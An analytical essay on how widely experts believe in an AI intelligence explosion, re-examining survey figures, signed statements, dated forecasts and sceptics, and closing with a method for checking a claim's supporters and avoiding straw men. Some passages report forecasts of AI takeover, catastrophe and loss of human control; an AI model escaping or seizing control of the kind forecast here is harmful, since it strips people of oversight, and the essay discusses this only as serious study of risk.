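titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through similar arithmetic. With p at 23%, a at 90% and b at 20%, the answer would be about 36%. The equation also works backwards, as p = (s − b)/(a − b), and the same answer of 23% can then come from people with very different beliefs.

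| Would choose "rapid" if it happened | Would choose "rapid" if it did not | Chance of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The original report is correct only if everyone trusts the panel to judge the outcome perfectly, as in the top row. The panelists also probably didn't all do this calculation, because few people would attempt it in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster has said that he misread the question. Some of the answers may therefore be probabilities, and nobody can tell which ones.

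A later survey gives another reason to doubt that experts thought rapid progress had a 23% chance. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 80%, with a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 if it happened at all. Together these imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, yet the rapid scenario requires AI at least as capable nine years earlier. The comparison is rough because it sets a 2026 median against a 2025 average, which a few very confident people could have raised.

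The same calculation changes that survey's best-known result. The institute reported a median date of 2050 for AGI, but this also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so the typical expert would put the date for a 50% chance somewhat later. The question also refers to what panelists will agree on, but the institute asked for the probability that a majority would agree, so there is no confusion about vote shares.

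The institute corrected its mistake quickly. Murphy and colleagues published the paper on 10 November 2025, and on 20 November Bouchard questioned whether the figures were probabilities. By 2 December, after an exchange with titotal, the institute had changed both the paper and the launch post, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the original paper and an automatic summary below the corrected post still have the old wording.

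The institute had a good reason for its unusual question. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. A co-author of the report told titotal that the mistake did not greatly affect the paper's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that point but replied that readers care most about this question. titotal suggested asking people directly for their own probabilities, alongside a question that the institute can score.

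The correction doesn't address Bouchard's other complaint. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that unload dishwashers, and the question offered no option for a world in which AI stagnates. This high starting point could have led panelists to expect more progress than they otherwise would have. The author who replied said that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The label "slow" doesn't help much in interpreting votes when one reader considers the scenario wildly optimistic and another thinks it describes the present.

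### What experts expect if progress is rapid

More recent surveys asked panelists to assume that a scenario comes true by 2030 and to forecast what would follow. The results show how the experts imagine very capable AI. The table gives median expert forecasts from two Forecasting Research Institute publications, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which cover surveys from May to July 2026.

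| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| US cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths in 2050 from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Assuming this scenario, experts expected the economies of rich countries to be growing by only 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate but far below the 30% that Davidson calls explosive. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in those countries would reach 10% or more.

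These are modest effects for a world that has had such AI for decades. If most panelists thought that it would soon improve itself far beyond human ability and that this would quickly transform the economy, the median forecasts should be much more extreme. Most of them must therefore doubt at least one of those steps. The forecasts don't show which, because someone could expect extremely intelligent machines by 2032 and still think that poverty, weak health systems and slow institutions would hold back the benefits. Many panelists gave such reasons for their health forecasts.

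The catastrophe forecasts also show that people can worry about an outcome without expecting it. A 10% chance that AI is involved in the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity is a frightening estimate, but a person who gives it still thinks such a catastrophe probably won't happen, even if AI progress is rapid.

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its panel survey of November and December 2025 around the idea that AI might cause an explosion of capabilities by improving AI, but the survey addressed this idea only indirectly. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the questions covered programming tests, hiring, company valuations and data centres. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 2.6 times as much capacity in 2030 as in 2024, which fits the International Energy Agency's ordinary projections. This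 is weak evidence that the experts don't expect an explosion, since a software explosion could happen on existing chips.

### The panels' record so far

The median expert in that survey expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a benchmark of very hard programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 added just two.

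Forecasters came closer on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. In April and May 2026 they predicted that the length would rise from an hour and a half to about three and a half hours by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a new Anthropic model, so most of the predicted rise had happened with more than seven months left in the year.

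In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The result favors the view he argued for in 2025, that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he found that his own forecasts had also underestimated progress.

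These errors concern how fast AI improved while people were still doing much of the research, so they don't show that the panels are wrong about an explosion. But they do give panelists a reason to change their minds, and the institute can measure whether they have because it asks the same people some of its questions again. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their average forecast of AI's importance by 2040, on the ten-level scale where electricity is level 8, rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Todd places both superforecasters and the public among the worst underestimators. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', while the public's hardly changed.

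## Signed statements and named forecasts

Surveys and panels mostly report opinions without names, so they can't show what a particular scientist or executive thinks. In 2026 many well-known people in AI signed texts about automated AI research and what it might lead to. A signature commits a person only to the wording of the text, so signing one of them doesn't necessarily mean that a person believes in an intelligence explosion.

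### Twenty-two authors and the word "could"

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances "into months or less". The definition specifies how fast AI must progress but not how capable it must become. If AI squeezed three years of progress into six months and then slowed down again, that would count as an explosion whether or not AI ended up far beyond human level. They admit in a note that it is "tricky" to specify exactly what would count.

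They are fairly confident that AI is on course to take over most AI research and development within a few years, and perhaps all of it. Part of their evidence is Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The length of tasks that AI can complete has also doubled about every three months since 2024, and they tentatively project that, if this continues, AI will be able to handle projects of several months by mid-2028.

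They say only that an intelligence explosion "could" follow, or that automation "might soon" trigger one, and they give no probability. They think productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

Their calculation of the possible speed-up assumes that AI has taken over all the research. If A is the quality of AI software, then

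dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β),

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, as recent ones have, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times faster than today, and a year's worth takes about five weeks.

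The paper's calculation stops there, but the equation can be taken further. The next 34 doublings would take less than two months and bring the total to 43, enough for software to reach the physical limits that Davidson and colleagues estimated. Taken literally, the equation produces the strong version in about 19 months.

But the paper warns against taking this result literally, because such equations break down at the extreme, where they imply infinite progress. The result also depends on r staying above 1 and no other bottleneck appearing. In two of the three research areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1, and a value below 1 would mean that progress fades. The paper also notes that software and computing power improved together in the past, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after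 a model's initial training, so the true value of r could be higher.

All 22 authors therefore endorse the claim that an explosion is possible and serious enough that governments should prepare for it. An author could have signed whether they gave the strong version a 5% chance or a 90% chance.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories find it hard to predict how much this will speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that AI will rapidly accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

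They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They want the world to have the option of slowing down, which is a weaker demand than calling for an immediate slowdown.

The statement includes no timeframe or probability. People could also lose control of AI systems that are only slightly better than they are. Even the sentence about being close to automation only describes what the companies believe, so a signatory could doubt that automation is close.

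The 76 personal comments published with the statement show how much the signatories differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and compares the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, much as Yudkowsky did. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, thinks the companies are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people by almost every measure of intelligence, which is a forecast about ability rather than acceleration. Laura Weidinger of Google considers what should follow if AI proves as transformational as electricity. That would be level 8 on the Forecasting Research Institute's scale, well below the rise of humans. Gao's comment is good evidence that he expects an explosion, but it isn't evidence of what Weidinger expects.

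The number of signatures also does not show how common any belief is. To estimate that, we would need to know how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign, and some of them may have agreed with the warning but disliked the request to the government.

### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, is more informative because it compares several possible futures and says which ones the company finds likely. Favaro and Clark use the term "recursive self-improvement" only when an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. They write, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable".

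In the first future, progress stalls, which they think is unlikely. In the second, AI does much of the work of building better AI, but people still choose the research directions and judge the results. They think the evidence suggests that AI is probably heading toward this future. In the third, AI systems build their own successors and progress depends almost entirely on computing power. They call this "plausible".

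Anthropic's June essay predicted a large and growing speed-up, limited by whatever people still have to do themselves, but it did not predict the strong version. Favaro and Clark say human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. Even in the third future, they expect some things to stay slow, such as finding out what a drug does over decades of use or waiting for the next election.

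The essay's best-known figure is that Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI quadrupled their output, which the company suspects is also too high.

They also tested whether AI can judge what to do next in research. They picked 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had gone off course, showed AI models the work up to that point, and had another AI model compare each suggestion with what the researcher did. The best model's suggestion was judged better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. This suggests that AI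 can help researchers avoid mistakes before it can replace their judgement.

The month before, Clark had written in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that people "might soon" be able to build an AI system that could develop its own successor, and that the process would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world". He was bolder there about the effects, but just as cautious about whether the process would start.

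Clark also signed *Pacing the Frontier* and co-wrote the paper with Chan, as did Pachocki and the computer scientist Dawn Song. Adding up the supporters of these texts would therefore count some people more than once.

### Forecasts with dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, makes much more definite claims. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

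They had made their previous forecast less than three months earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed their minds most. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on an index of AI capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

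From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate, which corresponds to roughly 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. But METR's estimate of the overall acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, and the same rough arithmetic would then give an effect of only about 1.3 times.

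The group used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
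| Run the group's full model, keeping only results that match a 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

These methods give fairly similar results, but they are not independent, since they rely heavily on METR's assessment and on reports from people inside AI companies.

Accepting the dates also doesn't commit anyone to the strong version. The straight-line method gives 2027 as the date for a superhuman researcher without assuming any further acceleration, so someone could accept that date and still expect steady progress afterwards.

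The group's members do expect an explosion, and the rest of their title is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *AI 2027*, the scenario they published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating computer programming to superintelligence within a single year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by several measures AI was progressing at only about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. They calculated that at 65% the same transition would still take less than two years, from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Of everyone in this section, the group comes closest to asserting the strong version, though its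 members are less confident than their title suggests, giving a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028.

Their forecasts have shifted substantially, both later and earlier. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025, a new forecasting model put the full automation of programming three to five years later than before, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's assessment then suggested that AI was already helping a great deal. A critic who quotes one of this group's forecasts should therefore give its date.

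Other forecasters reacted less strongly to the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He considers superintelligence that year a real possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome. He also reports that Paul Christiano, whose "slow takeoff" was already fairly fast, now predicts very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. This makes it more likely that Christiano holds the strong version, but AI could take over without first going far beyond human ability.

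The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), he calls this "a wild claim" and says that for the past year and a half he has argued that AI models lack basic learning abilities. Since 2030 is about four years away, his forecast doesn't by itself imply that AI will go from human level to superintelligence within two years.

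In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, separates two conclusions that others had combined. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The second conclusion depends on whether the feedback loop can speed up without more chips, and Anthropic's chip supply was not fixed while METR was measuring.

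### The doubters

Ramez Naam had earlier argued that intelligence gets harder to design as it increases. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published shortly before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and is superhuman in some narrow fields. He expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of almost any other technology, but calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, and even stronger to run away.

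In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, a loop 5–10 times too weak means each improvement leads to only 0.1 to 0.2 more on average. A hundred improvements made by people would lead to between 11 and 25 more before the chain died out.

Chan and colleagues also think AI's contribution is still below the threshold, but they disagree with Naam about how far below it is and what full automation would change. The central estimates of r they cite are above 1, while Naam doubts, on present evidence, that even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away.

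METR's assessment weakens Naam's argument that there were no signs of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. This evidence does not refute Naam's main claim, because AI could double the pace of research while the process still depended on ever more chips and money. Naam also wrote "I could be wrong", pointing out that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

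The blogger Noah Smith published the essay with an introduction in which he described a "widespread belief" in a fast takeoff among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety, though he gave no figures. Smith is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" either way.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues tested whether AI can do original research, using a method they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI system the central questions of two good, unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, allowed six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The AI did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors clearly rejected both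 results. A second AI model, using different supporting software, failed in the same way.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have preferred their own approaches. Anthropic reports an apparently opposite result. Its researchers asked AI agents to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers achieved about 23% of the possible improvement in a week, while the agents achieved 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The two experiments are compatible if AI is excellent at improving a score but poor at deciding which questions are worth researching.

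Anthropic replies that AI research rarely advances through flashes of insight. Most progress, it says, comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI systems already do well. If so, AI could greatly speed up research before it learns to choose good questions.

Narayanan puts little weight on his own group's results, because he thinks AI might soon overcome the weaknesses they found. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's automation figures, he argues that handing a task to AI, automating the whole research process, and making progress faster are three different things. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, he says, but they still need programmers and release new software only moderately faster. He expects that people will still be needed for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify, so even automating every task would cause no sudden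 jump.

However, Narayanan thinks fully autonomous self-improvement could upset the balance that keeps people in control, and he considers it a more useful target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He is therefore closer on policy to the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* than one would expect from his forecast.

### Money and reputation

AI companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom and points out that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares, which aimed to value the company at $1.4 trillion. He describes the report as "commissioned" by Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says it took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its AI.

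The redactions are a more serious problem than payment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. This is believable, since a company that had found a way to speed up research would want to hide it. But outsiders can't check the conclusions against the removed evidence.

Companies also have reasons to play down acceleration. If they admit that their systems may soon improve themselves, they invite regulation and have to explain how they will keep control. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

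Todd compared forecasts with events and found that anyone who took company leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. This makes it hard to dismiss the leaders' forecasts as mere advertising. However, he was comparing predictions about AI's abilities, and the leaders' record on those doesn't show that they are right about an intelligence explosion.

Independent writers also have reputations to protect. The AI Futures Project is best known for a scenario set in 2027, so its members look better if an intelligence explosion happens on that schedule. Yet they publicly pushed their dates back in 2025, which suggests that they don't simply defend the scenario. Narayanan is known for describing AI as a normal technology and would have to explain himself if an intelligence explosion happened. Naam's scepticism is harder to attribute to habit, because Smith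 describes him as normally among the most wide-eyed of techno-optimists. The interviews showed that academics may also keep quiet about an idea that their colleagues consider disreputable.

A company's spending can be better evidence of sincere belief than what it tells investors. Above Naam's essay, Smith reproduces a social media post about Noam Brown of OpenAI. It reports that Brown said the company's top priority was AI that does AI research, ahead of models that sell. If the post is accurate, OpenAI is giving up some immediate income to pursue that research. But the possible reward is so large that a company might make the same choice even if it thought the chance of success was only one in ten.

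## How to check whether a claim has real supporters

Before attacking a belief, a critic should find out roughly how many people hold it, if any. This takes seven steps.

1. Write the claim down with its quantity, speed and date. "AI will explode" is too vague to look for. "AI will go from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing them within two years, starting before 2035" specifies what grows, how fast and when. If the supposed believers give no date, leave it out.
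2. Find a named person who asserts the claim in their own text. A critic looking for someone who believes in infinite growth might pick Kurzweil, but he writes that growth rates will stay finite. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, reports that Hinton and Bengio expect superintelligence "in as little as five years". That could be the early end of a wide range, and only their own words can settle it.
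3. Check that the text is current. The same article, from March 2025, reports that Paul Christiano thought a slow ramp-up more likely than runaway self-improvement. By late 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he was predicting very rapid progress.
4. Choose the population. Nobody has a list of all futurists from which to draw a random sample, so a critic of "futurists" has to name individuals or settle for a narrower group that someone has surveyed.
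5. Read the survey question itself. It may define its terms oddly or ask for something other than a belief, as when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists to predict a vote share.
6. Decide what credence counts as support before looking at the answers.
7. Report the share together with its denominator, meaning the number of people who answered that particular question, and say who they were and when they answered.

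One named supporter shows that someone holds a belief, but showing that the belief is common requires a survey. If a careful search finds no supporters, some people may still hold the belief without having published it, but a critic has no grounds for attributing it to anyone.

### How the threshold changes the answer

Suppose that ten researchers give an intelligence explosion these probabilities:

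1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 45%, 45%, 50%, 60%, 80%, 95%

The mean is 39.4% and the median is 45%. The share of supporters depends on where the critic draws the line.

| Credence that counts as support | Share of the ten |
|---|---|
| More than 40% | 60% |
| At least 50% | 40% |
| More than 50% | 30% |
| More than 90% | 10% |

A campaigner could report that six of these ten researchers give an intelligence explosion more than a 40% chance. A sceptic could reply that six of the ten think it probably won't happen, since they answered below 50%. Both statements are true, because the two researchers who answered 45% belong to both groups.

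The mean can mislead too. If the four most sceptical researchers moved up to 40%, the mean would rise to 53.5%, and a journalist might report that researchers now consider an explosion likely. But still only three of the ten would think it more likely than not, and the median would stay at 45%.

The right threshold depends on what the critic wants to say. "They believe it will happen" requires at least a credence above 50%, and "they are convinced" requires something like 90%. For "they take it seriously", 10% may be enough. Critics should choose the threshold before they see the answers, because afterward they can usually find one that gives the result they hoped for.

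### How 53% became a majority of believers

Hastings-Woodhouse writes that in the 2023 Expert Survey "53% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely". But respondents chose from probability bands, and the 53% is the sum of the top three. The lowest of these, "about even chance", starts at 41%, so the total may include people who thought the argument was more likely wrong than right.

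The 53% figure may be too high, depending on what respondents in the 41–60% band had in mind, which the published answers don't show. If their views were spread evenly over the whole numbers from 41 to 60, about 42% of all respondents put the argument's chance of being right at 50% or higher. If they all meant exactly 50%, the 53% is correct as written, but only 29% of all respondents thought the argument more likely right than wrong.

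AI Impacts, which ran the survey, was more careful. On its page about the 2022 round, it reports that 54% chose one of the top three answers, which it says corresponds to a probability above 40%. It is easy to misreport "about even or better" as "at least 50%". A sceptic could make the same mistake in the other direction by adding up the bottom three bands from 2023 and claiming that 71% of researchers gave an intelligence explosion no more than a 50% chance.

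The sentence also presents a rating of the argument as a forecast, although the argument is only about what *could* happen *if* AI systems do nearly all research and development. Someone who gives the argument a 60% chance of being broadly correct, but sees only a 50% chance that AI will ever do nearly all research, should put the probability of this kind of explosion at about 30% at most. Hastings-Woodhouse does quote part of the argument in her next sentence, including the word "could", so an attentive reader has some warning.

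According to AI Impacts, only 299 of the survey's 2,778 participants received this question and answered it, so the 53% represents about 158 people. She introduces the survey as having the largest sample of machine learning researchers to date, which is likely to make readers think that 53% of all participants, or nearly 1,500 people, gave this answer. The smaller number of answers also makes the percentage less precise than the size of the whole survey suggests.

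An accurate version of the claim would say that in October 2023, 299 AI researchers rated an argument that AI-driven research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of these researchers, 29% thought the argument was more than 60% likely to be broadly correct, and another 24% gave it about even odds.

The same article gives "a couple of decades" as the machine learning community's median guess for superintelligent AI. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't cite a survey for this. The 2023 forecast of similar length, 24 years, was for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and most respondents did not expect superintelligence to follow within two years. Writing down what was being forecast first would have shown that HLMI and superintelligence are different milestones.

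### What the missing 85% might think

Even the accurate version describes only people who replied. Let r be the response rate and s the share of respondents who support a claim. If none of the people who stayed silent support it, the true share is rs. If they all do, it is rs + (1 − r). With 15% replying and 53% of them rating the argument above 40%, the limits are

0.15 × 0.53 ≈ 8% and 0.08 + 0.85 = 93%.

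The gap between the limits is 1 − r, here 85 percentage points, whatever the respondents said. Sending the survey to ten times as many people wouldn't narrow it, but getting a larger share of them to reply would.

Both extremes are very implausible, so these limits don't justify dismissing the survey altogether. The true share could be 8% only if none of the roughly 15,700 researchers who didn't reply would have rated the argument above 40%. Whether people replied would have had to depend on their opinion about a question that most of them had never seen. The vague invitation and the payment offered to everyone make that even less likely.

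A more realistic approach is to ask what would happen if supporters were somewhat more or less likely to reply. If they are k times as likely as everyone else, the true share is

p = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

The table applies this to the 53% who rated the argument above 40% and to the 29% who rated it above 60%.

| Supporters' chance of replying, compared with others' | True share above 40% | True share above 60% |
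|---|---|---|
| Four times as high | 22% | 9% |
| Twice as high | 36% | 17% |
| The same | 53% | 29% |
| Half as high | 69% | 45% |
| A quarter as high | 82% | 62% |

The survey can't establish that most AI researchers rate the argument at about even or better, because that majority would become a minority if supporters were twice as likely to reply as other researchers. It is much stronger evidence against the view that almost nobody finds the argument likely. Even if supporters were four times as likely to reply, 9% of the researchers contacted, or more than 1,600 people, would rate it above 60%.

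AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll that gives some idea of the size of the bias. It suggests that perhaps 10% of the people who didn't take part stayed away for reasons connected with their opinions, though AI Impacts considers even that figure unlikely. If the figure is right and all of these people would have rated the argument at 40% or below, the true share falls from 53% to about 48%, assuming the other nonrespondents think like the respondents.

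Enthusiasts could have pushed the result the other way. AI Impacts estimates that roughly 10.3% of respondents at most belong to the AI safety community, because that is the share who had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. If all of them rated the argument above 40%, removing them would also leave the share who did so at about 48%.

These calculations cover only two sources of bias. People who are more interested in the subject also hold somewhat different opinions. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of such machines gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. Nobody has published the same comparison for the explosion argument, but Grace and colleagues have made the anonymised answers public, so a critic who suspects that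 enthusiasts produced the result can compare the two groups.

### Thorstad's footnote

David Thorstad thinks the idea of a rapid intelligence explosion is false, but he cites evidence that people believe it. In the November 2022 working paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he writes that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the hypothesis, and he supports this with a footnote on the 2016 Expert Survey. According to the footnote, respondents' median probability of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI was 10%, and over half gave more than 40% to "a weakened form of the intelligence explosion argument".

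Thorstad cites an earlier round of the question that Hastings-Woodhouse misreported. In that round, from 2016, the top three bands added up to 51%. Thorstad correctly describes these bands as "greater than 40%" and warns readers that the argument is weaker than the hypothesis he is attacking. His use of a figure that makes his target look so popular is evidence that he is a fair critic.

Thorstad also specifies the hypothesis he is targeting, which is that the general intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a sharp break in human history. To show how much growth this involves, he cites the hypothesis's supporters, including Chalmers's comparison with a mouse and Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel's minimum of 100 to 1,000 times the human level. In another footnote, he separates this hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious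 but worth serious consideration.

The footnote doesn't fully prove the claim he cites it for. A median of 10% shows that most respondents did not expect superintelligence within two years, and the median could be 10% even if nobody endorsed the idea. Better evidence for a "nontrivial minority" is that 29% of respondents in 2016 rated the weakened argument above 60%, a figure he leaves out. But nobody asked them about machines hundreds of times more intelligent than people, and some of the 29% would surely have hesitated to endorse that.

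Some of his named supporters fit only part of the description. Chalmers defends the mouse comparison, but by "soon after" he meant within decades, so he is a poor example of someone who expects machines to surpass people quickly. Bostrom is a better example because he gives actual lengths of time. Good wrote in 1965 and Solomonoff in 1985, so their papers show where the idea came from, but evidence that researchers still hold it has to come from the surveys.

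In the version published in 2024, Thorstad keeps the phrase "nontrivial minority" but cuts the numbers from the footnote, which now only lists five surveys. Readers have to look up the surveys to find out how large the minority is. He also toned down his own claims. He now calls the growth assumptions "undersupported" instead of "implausible", and he added "though others may disagree" to his statement that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. The addition is sensible because he had just said that a noticeable share of the experts disagree.

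### When criticism becomes a straw man

A straw man is a version of an opponent's view that a critic has made easier to defeat. Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that it works only on people who don't notice the misrepresentation, and that the only way to detect it is to know the opponent's actual view. For beliefs about AI, that requires the kind of checking described above.

Aikin and Casey's *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) distinguishes three forms of straw man argument. The ordinary form distorts what somebody said. For example, Ord finds an intelligence explosion credible but thinks it probably won't happen. A critic who lists him among the people who think it will happen is distorting his view.

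A "weak man" is an accurate account of the opposition's worst argument. For example, the astronomer Gerald Hawkins based his equation for "mindsteps" on five data points, and it is fair to say that this proves little. The criticism becomes unfair when the critic treats Hawkins as typical of everyone who expects progress to accelerate.

A critic commits the "hollow man" fallacy by inventing a silly view and attributing it to a vague group, often with the words "some say". The claim "Some people in Silicon Valley think AI will become infinitely intelligent overnight" is probably an example unless the critic can name someone who thinks this.

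Aikin and Casey argue that none of these is always a fallacy. Teachers exaggerate to make a point, and refuting a bad argument can be useful, particularly if many people believe it. Aikin and Casey think the fault lies in using the weak version to end a discussion too early, or to suggest that opponents aren't competent enough to deserve a hearing.

By that standard, a critic can fairly attack a claim that has few supporters. A claim's truth doesn't depend on how many people support it, and a small group can have a large influence. Thorstad says that the singularity hypothesis helped move a great deal of charitable money from global health to preventing disasters such as an AI catastrophe. If he is right, the hypothesis would deserve scrutiny even if only a handful of donors and their advisers believed it.

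A critic who finds that few people hold a claim should say so, and shouldn't treat refuting it as refuting similar, more popular claims. Proving that nothing can grow to infinity doesn't refute the strong version, which needs only a large finite rise, and refuting the strong version wouldn't show that AI can't make research ten times faster. Someone who refutes infinite growth and concludes that AI companies have nothing to worry about is attacking a straw man, even if their argument about infinity is correct.

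A threshold of 10% is the right one for a critic who wants to target a more widely held view. The median answer in 2023 was 10%, so at least half of the 282 respondents gave a probability of 10% or more that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI. Even allowing for the question's loose wording, a critic who argues that the probability is one in a thousand disagrees with at least half of the respondents, most of whom would never call themselves believers in an intelligence explosion.

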